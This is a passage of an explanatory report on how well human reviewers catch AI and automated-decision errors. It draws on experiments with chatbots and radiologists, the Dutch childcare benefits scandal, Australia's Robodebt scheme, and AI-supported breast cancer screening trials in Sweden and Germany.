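In the first of three experiments at the Wharton business school, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could consult the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

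Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

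The same participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. If officials rejected answers at the same rates, d would be at most 0.20 and f would be 0.07. Review would reduce errors only if the model was right less than about 73% of the time.

Professional reviewers should do better than these participants, who had no special training. Many probably consulted the chatbot because they were stuck, and its wrong answers were also the ones they were most likely to think of themselves. The experiment shows how people use a chatbot when they want help with a problem, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for its mistakes.

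### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Both figures are in *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results.

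When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (a gain of 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (a loss of 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
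| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird images, the AI alone made 27 errors per 100 and people working with it made 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63%. The AI also helped them, since their accuracy without it was 81%. On the hotel reviews, people overturned more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

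The losses came from tasks that required choosing between fixed options, such as diagnoses or fraud labels. Open-ended work such as writing showed an average gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. All of these experiments predate today's models, and their results varied so widely that the averages are of little use for predicting the effect in any single workplace.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong when the AI is better than most of its reviewers. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers scored their assessments against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists, since many chest conditions have no definitive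 test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but they became no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. The AI's advice improved their assessments when it was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

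The researchers attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, and they treated those probabilities as independent of their own readings, although they and the AI looked at the same X-ray. Suppose half of a group of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's risk at 80%. If the two findings were independent, they would justify an estimate of 94%, because odds of 4 to 1 from each multiply to 16 to 1. If both rely on the same shadow on the image, the risk is still 80%.

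Doctors can fail to benefit from language models in much the same way. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Reviewers underuse good advice in some experiments and accept bad advice in others. Both can happen when people cannot tell which outputs are right. If that is the problem, telling officials to trust the model less would mostly replace one kind of mistake with the other, because they would catch more errors but also overturn more correct labels.

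### Why reviewers miss errors

*Anchoring* is the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. An official who opens a file marked "fraudulent" may read an irregular payslip as confirmation, when the same payslip in an unmarked file would have looked like a sign of seasonal work. The inexperienced readers of brain scans behaved in much the same way. They had judged most of the same scans unremarkable when no AI finding was shown.

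Vigilance also falls when errors are rare. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears, and a good model makes few errors. Nicolas Spatola found a related effect in the experiments reported in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). People who received direct answers came to rely on them and later missed even obvious errors.

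Laboratory estimates of d may therefore be too high for practice. The Wharton chatbot was wrong about half the time and the mammogram suggestions 30% of the time, while a model with 97% accuracy is wrong 3% of the time. The cases can also be unrepresentative. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas screening finds about five or six cancers per thousand women. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether people try less hard in an experiment, where no patient is at risk, and found their radiologists about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

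Workload makes careful checking harder. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle and counted unfinished puzzles as wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who used it regularly answered 12.1% of puzzles correctly with the time limit, compared with 20.4% without it. But participants adopted its wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it (72% and 75%). The limit seems to have made people less able to find the right answer, but not much more trusting of the chatbot.

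At work, targets and queues put pressure on reviewers. Spatola argues that when employers count closed cases and officials must justify every disagreement with the system, accepting its output becomes the rational choice. An AI that produces work faster also gives people more to check. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites an eight-month study of a US technology company where generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

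Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check AI advice. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel, to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI use became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

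This loss of skill has to be weighed against what the AI adds while it is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, also in Sánchez's review, the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Lost skill matters most when the system fails or is given unfamiliar cases, which is when reviewers are most needed. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills, and benefits officials could likewise decide some claims without the model.

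### Confident errors

When a model is highly confident in a wrong answer, the case may get too low a priority to be reviewed, and a reviewer who does open the file has a reason to look less closely. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how confident wording affects people. In the study, 301 participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

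In the first experiment, participants saw the models' normal explanations but not their internal probabilities. They rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey to participants.

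In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For every question, they showed each of the three openings to different people, regardless of the model's internal confidence. Participants trusted an answer more when its wording was more certain, so confident wording also raised trust in wrong answers. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so an expert might rely less on the wording.

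In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants were about as sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

The invented example of 1,000 outputs shows how this could affect a benefits office. It has 72 errors among the 600 labels at 95% confidence and 130 among the other 400. Suppose officials review everything and catch 60% of the errors with lower confidence, but only 20% of those shown at 95%. They would miss 52 lower-confidence errors and about 58 at 95%. The 95% labels would then account for more than half of the remaining errors, up from 36% before review.

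Automation bias can make reviewing these labels look like a waste of money. With the earlier illustrative costs and f at 2%, checking a label with 95% confidence would save 544 euros before the cost of review if officials caught 60% of errors. If they caught 20%, it would save 64 euros, less than the 100 euros that a review costs. The office could conclude that confident labels are not worth checking, when it would do better to change how officials check them.

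Agarwal and colleagues' finding that confident advice helped radiologists is consistent with this. A confident AI is right in most cases, so moving towards its advice improves radiologists' assessments on average. That average includes the few patients for whom the AI is confidently wrong, and moving towards its advice makes their assessments worse.

### Which safeguards help

In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for these proposals is uneven.

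**Displayed uncertainty.** Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. To simulate a system whose wording matches the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which the two happened to agree. People became better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one, so the warning would be more useful to an official who can pass a doubtful claim to a specialist. If the model is 97% confident in a wrong answer, displaying that confidence cannot flag the error and may well reassure the official.

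**Explanations** also made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's trust without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to a Stanford University analysis cited by Spatola, explanations reduce overreliance if checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. For a benefits official, a link to the two conflicting payslips would probably be more useful than a page of fluent reasoning about them.

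General training about AI does not seem to be enough for people to check its advice well. Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example cases and figures on the AI's performance beforehand, but the radiologists still combined its probabilities with their own judgement badly.

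If reviewers record a decision before seeing the AI's output, the output cannot anchor that decision, but it can still sway their final one. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients alone and then again with the AI. The researchers pooled these results with those of another group that had also assessed each patient with and without the AI. In the pooled data, the AI's advice helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the assessments of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

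In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is what a hospital would want. Others trusted the AI more than their own judgement, and this was the main reason for changes in confidence alone. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice is therefore most useful if reviewers must look at the evidence again before changing a decision. It also requires a full assessment of every case, which takes up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

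**Rewards and feedback.** In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted more of its right answers, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. This is the clearest improvement in any of these experiments, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because they received money and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

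**Planted test errors.** Benefits officials rarely learn whether a decision was right, so an office that wants to give them prompt feedback has to create cases with known answers. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The Wharton result on feedback indirectly supports planting errors in AI advice, though solving puzzles with instant feedback is very different from reviewing benefit claims. If the AI is 97% accurate, an official would see three real errors in a hundred claims, and adding five planted ones would give the official more reason to stay alert.

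Planted errors also let the office measure d directly. If officials catch 30 of 100, d is probably between about 21% and 39%. The test should include wrong labels shown at high confidence, since officials may do worse on those. The planted errors have to be realistic for the estimate to be reliable, and the office has to remove every one before it affects a real claimant.

**A second reviewer.** Two people catch more errors than one if they miss different ones. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right on 45.5% of the images with wrong suggestions. If two of them made unrelated mistakes, at least one would be right about 70% of the time. If both had seen the same wrong suggestion, they would tend to fail on the same images, and in the worst case the second would add nothing. According to The Straits Times, Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign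 off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This rule probably works better if the senior engineer tests the change instead of reading the AI's account of it. A second benefits official would likewise do better reviewing the claimant's file without seeing the model's label or the first official's verdict.

A second reviewer can add still more by bringing information the model lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, seeing the clinical history improved radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not. In a benefits office, the missing information may come from a phone call to the claimant or the employer.

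**Dividing the cases.** Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should assess each patient, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than a radiologist with AI advice. This avoids the mistakes people make when they combine AI advice with their own judgment, but no radiologist would see the AI's confident errors. A hospital using this approach would still need radiologists to read a random sample of the AI's cases without seeing its verdict.

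## Automated benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

Benefit agencies in the Netherlands and Australia had weeks to decide each case, whereas participants in the experiments had seconds or minutes. Agency officials could also telephone a claimant or ask for a payslip before deciding. Both agencies still wrongly demanded money from a very large number of people. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed applications selected by a self-learning model without knowing why it had selected them. In Australia, a fixed rule calculated debts, and in most cases no official checked them.

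### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), its share ranges from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so families sometimes have to return part of it.

Paying benefits before checking claims leaves the system open to fraud. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had wanted a harder line on fraud since 2011, and this case made them more determined.

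The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in 2013. The most detailed account of the model is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020. The model learned from past applications that the tax authority had marked correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard with points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the software added up the points for every new or changed application and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled the incorrect ones.

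Each month, officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The system automatically approved applications with low scores. The tax authority also described a review threshold of 0.8, with the highest-scoring applications below it filling any remaining places. The two accounts are consistent only if fewer than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013. The surviving scorecards confirm its use from March 2016 until October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The director of the benefits department said that being a foreigner raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but no indicator measured that. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens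 concluded that using nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

Another weakness of the training method was that the model's examples of incorrect applications depended on the tax authority's own earlier judgements. If officials wrongly marked an application incorrect and it went into the training data, similar families would then get higher risk scores. An article in the AI Incident Database adds that the tax authority kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and that being on it also raised a family's risk score. An official who knew about both a parent's blacklisting and their high score might therefore have counted the same suspicion twice, much as radiologists did when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

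### What the officials could see and do

The officials had real powers as the humans in the loop. They could examine the details the parent had entered, phone the parent, request documents in writing or invite the parent to a counter. If everything was in order, they released the benefit with any arrears.

Officials could not see which indicators had produced the score. If the screen had shown an unusually long distance between home and childcare, an official could have asked whether the parent worked near the centre, and closed the file if so. With only a high score, the official had no specific suspicion to rule out and had to search the whole file for something wrong. Automation bias could then lead the official to treat the score itself as evidence.

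Meanwhile, the family went without the money. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which document was missing, often got no answer. The official handling the file could not have told them why the model had selected it.

### From a mistake on a form to a fraud label

The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, not the risk of fraud, but officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a small mistake. The tax authority could stop the benefit and demand back everything it had already paid over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution. Better calibration would not have helped these families, because the model's high score was right that the application contained a mistake, and the error was in the accusation that followed.

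Suppose a year of childcare costs 12,000 euros. A low-income family gets 11,520 euros from the state and pays the other 480. If part of the 480 arrives late, the family could have to repay all 11,520. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about 4,000, so the poorest families faced the largest repayment demands.

Another rule removed the remaining discretion. Parents labelled as fraudsters automatically got the additional label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if they had to repay more than 3,000 euros or had received more than 10,000 in a year, and they then lost the right to repay in instalments. Both families in the example would be over the limit. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority used the 3,000-euro limit only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

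Demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and families lost jobs and homes. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a court case about a mother from whom the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than 200,000 euros, though it was entitled to only part of that. It seized part of her wages, leaving her 1,359 euros of a gross monthly salary of about 3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, and the State did not dispute this. The court in The Hague held the State liable to her three children as well, though it considered the family's case exceptional.

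How much of the damage began with the model is unclear. At 100 applications a month, officials would have received about 7,000 from it between 2013 and 2018, while the scandal affected tens of thousands of families. Other investigations came from a team that looked for organised fraud, often at childcare agencies. The tax authority says that this team sometimes looked up risk scores for extra information but did not use them to choose its cases. People made some of the worst decisions without the model. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality, although more than 97% of them had no other connection with the warning.

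### How the Dutch errors came to light

Each family saw only its own letters, so the pattern was easiest to see for people who dealt with many families. According to NL Times, half the parents at a daycare centre in Almere had lost their benefit, and the centre noticed that almost all of them were of foreign origin. At the end of 2016, a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official had an Excel file listing parents' second nationalities.

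The data protection authority received a tip about this in April 2017 and questioned the tax authority. In July the tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that the first statement was incorrect and the second incomplete. Inspectors who looked at the computer system that day found second nationalities in it. In January 2020 the system still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens.

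In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. From 2018, press reports turned the affair into a national scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and in January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned.

### Robodebt and income averaging

The Australian government adopted the scheme popularly known as Robodebt in its 2015 budget. According to the catalogue entry for the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments of benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

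Robodebt applied one fixed rule to everyone. It did not use machine learning or produce a confidence score, but it is still an example of overconfidence because its debt notices expressed no uncertainty. In effect, the government was 100% confident in every debt, so the scheme's overconfidence equalled the share of debts that were wrong.

The rule, *income averaging*, spread a person's income for the whole tax year evenly over the 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, the rule treated the difference as undeclared income. In an invented example, a student finishes her course in December and starts a job in January. Both periods fall in the same Australian tax year, which runs from July to June. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

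| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$500 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$50 | none claimed |
| Alleged overpayment | A$450 | none |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850. The student reported her earnings correctly and owes nothing. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it from July to December would get a demand for the same amount and owe all of it. Both earned A$26,000 over the year, so the annual total cannot show which of them is in debt.

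Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, wrote a report on income averaging for the Royal Commission. In The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that the method assumes stable earnings all year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic and tax years don't match. The rule therefore worked worst for the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

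### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, an official investigated any mismatch between tax and benefit records and could get payslips from the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt dropped this check. The department asked recipients to explain the mismatch, and if they did not reply or could not document their earnings, the system used their average earnings. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes a scheme with "little to no human oversight".

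This moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient. To disprove a debt, a former student might need five-year-old payslips from a café that had since closed. The cost of review (r in the formula) disappeared from the department's accounts only because recipients now did the work. The share of errors caught (d) came to depend on whether recipients had received the letter and kept their payslips.

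The department could have recognised many doubtful cases from its own records, which showed when each person had been on benefits. Averaging was especially risky for anyone who had claimed for only part of the year. If a rule had sent all such cases to an official, a person would have checked the case of the student in the example before the department demanded any money.

### Warnings and the Royal Commission

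APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was already drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Whiteford, who had warned about averaging in 2017, told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

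Recipients who appealed could win. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected the use of averaging in numerous decisions, but the scheme continued. The department corrected the individual debts and kept using the rule. Correcting an official's slip on appeal may settle the matter, but a false debt produced by a fixed rule casts doubt on every other debt calculated the same way.

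Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the royal commission into the Robodebt scheme, which began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. In her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the commission was also struck by how little interest there had been in making sure the scheme was lawful.

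The commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter, so their names are not public. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* lists 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. External oversight already existed but had failed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, published on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), highlights the report's damning comments on the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner.

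### What the errors cost

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Victims brought a class action in 2019. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop demands for A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation.

After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the victims went back to court. In 2025 the government agreed, subject to court approval, to pay them another A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with legal and administrative costs. TRT World puts the total for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. It also says the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion, but this figure probably includes debts that people never paid, because the refunds were less than half that amount.

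The Dutch tax authority's fines were small by comparison. The data protection authority fined it 2.75 million euros in December 2021 for its use of nationality data in childcare benefits. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another 3.7 million euros for its blacklist of fraud suspects, which broke privacy law in six ways, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The tax authority is part of the finance ministry, so it paid both fines with public money.

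Compensation costs far more. More than 69,000 parents applied, and the government had assessed all their applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent recognised as a victim gets at least 30,000 euros. Government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, give an average of about 40,400 euros and a total of more than 1.7 billion euros paid, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

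Many parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment are still waiting for additional damages. One way to claim them is through a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. In September 2026 the foundation was handling about 300 claims a month. It would need to handle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the September pace, more than half of those parents would still have no offer by then. On a government-run route, more than 2,300 parents were preparing claims in the summer of 2026, but only 75 had reached a final settlement, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller*. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* mentions thousands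 of pending objections and a total recovery budget approaching 12 billion euros.

The government promised the 30,000 euros before it had assessed individual cases, which seems to have caused errors in the opposite direction. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry replied that it could not establish a number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, nearly half the recognised parents were not victims, and those parents received at least 600 million euros in total, which they do not have to repay. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

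### The case for automation

The administrations had serious reasons to automate. The Dutch benefits service expected to pay 8.3 million allowances to more than 6 million households in 2025, worth about 22 billion euros, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). It pays more than 99.9% of them on time. If an official spent one hour on each allowance, the work would take about 5,000 people a full year. The Dutch system pays first and checks afterwards, and the director of the benefits department told the data protection authority that the risk model was meant to catch errors early and spare families large repayments later.

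A high volume of cases, however, is a much better reason to automate payments than to automatically flag people as suspect. The model sent officials about 100 applications a month, few enough to check each one carefully. The tax authority could have told officials why the model had chosen a case, and told parents what was wrong with their application, without slowing the other payments. Volume does explain the 3,000-euro rule for payment plans, but that rule saved time in a way that harmed families who could have repaid in instalments.

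Fraud was also real, but the pressure to fight it distorted how the tax authority measured success. The authority had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost, so a wrongful demand looked like a success if the family paid it. In the formula for when review is worthwhile, L for a false alarm should include the family's losses and the later compensation. The tax authority's budget counted neither, so checking more carefully would have appeared to cost it money twice, in officials' time and in lost recoveries. Australia had a similar incentive, because Robodebt was a budget measure.

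The savings did not last. Australia's bill of A$2.4 billion is about 40% more than all the unlawful debts it raised. The Dutch recovery budget is more than half a year's spending on all allowances. The Dutch comparison is less direct because the budget also covers harm unrelated to the model and any compensation paid to people who were not victims, whereas in Australia the averaging rule itself produced the debts.

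The Dutch dispute about selection by algorithm has continued. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*, published by the privacy group Bits of Freedom in October 2025, discusses press reports that the regulator considered more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms illegal. The tax authority calls this exaggerated, because in its letter the regulator only questioned whether the algorithms comply with European data protection law.

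Both agencies could have tested their systems with little staff time. The Dutch tax authority could have given officials 100 randomly chosen applications mixed with the 100 highest-scoring ones, without telling them which were which. If officials had found nearly as many faults in the random ones, the high scores would have been little help in finding faulty applications. In Australia, officials could have compared 400 randomly chosen averaged debts with payslips before sending any letters. That sample would have been enough to estimate the share of false debts to within about 5 percentage points. At three hours per case, the check would have taken 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one official.

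## Breast cancer screening in Sweden and Germany

Unlike the benefit agencies, breast screening programmes usually find out whether their decisions were right. A biopsy shows whether a woman with a suspicious scan has cancer, and cancer registries record tumours later found in women whose scans looked clear. Researchers in Sweden and Germany used such records to study what happens when an AI risk score influences how much attention radiologists give each scan.

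### Double reading

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Germany they work independently. If either considers the mammogram suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so the second opinion is less independent.

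The second reading finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an analysis of earlier studies in which it added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 women. Many countries don't have enough radiologists for double reading. It also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. *Interval cancers* are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

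### How MASAI used the risk score

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place in and around Malmö between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Sixteen radiologists read the scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

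The AI system, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. The company had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of scans would get each score. A 10 therefore meant that a scan was among the most suspicious, but not that the woman probably had cancer. A radiologist read each scan, and a score of 10 was the threshold for review by a second radiologist.

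Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but it hid these marks until the radiologist had examined the scan. The most suspicious 1% of scans carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score first, which makes anchoring more likely. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when it was high-risk. In the first analysis, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, the cancers were unevenly distributed.

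| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

Radiologists found no cancer in 13 out of 14 women with the highest score, 10, and in 72% of the top 1% of scans. A 10 would therefore be badly misleading if read as the model's confidence that a woman had cancer. The scores were still very good for ranking scans, because the highest-scoring 7% contained 85% of the detected cancers.

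This explains why one reader could be enough for most scans. Suppose adding a second radiologist increases the number of cancers found by 10%, which is close to the average in earlier studies. The second radiologist would then have to read about 10,000 scans with scores of 1 to 9 to find one more cancer, but only about 150 scans with a score of 10.

### The Swedish results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the results for the whole trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers.

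| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They often overruled the system, recalling only 39% of the women whose scans carried the extra flag, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had not overruled it, false alarms would have been much more common.

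Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because a programme can find more tumours without missing fewer dangerous ones. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the margin of uncertainty runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. They acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial was too small to show an improvement. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging but could be chance.

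The saving in radiologists' total working time is smaller than 44%, because reading screening scans is only part of a breast radiologist's job. The reading is also quick. At 50 scans an hour, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 970 hours. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI for every scan would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

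### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

The German study PRAIM was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. Each could choose for each scan whether to use viewing software with AI from Vara, a German company where some of the study's authors work.

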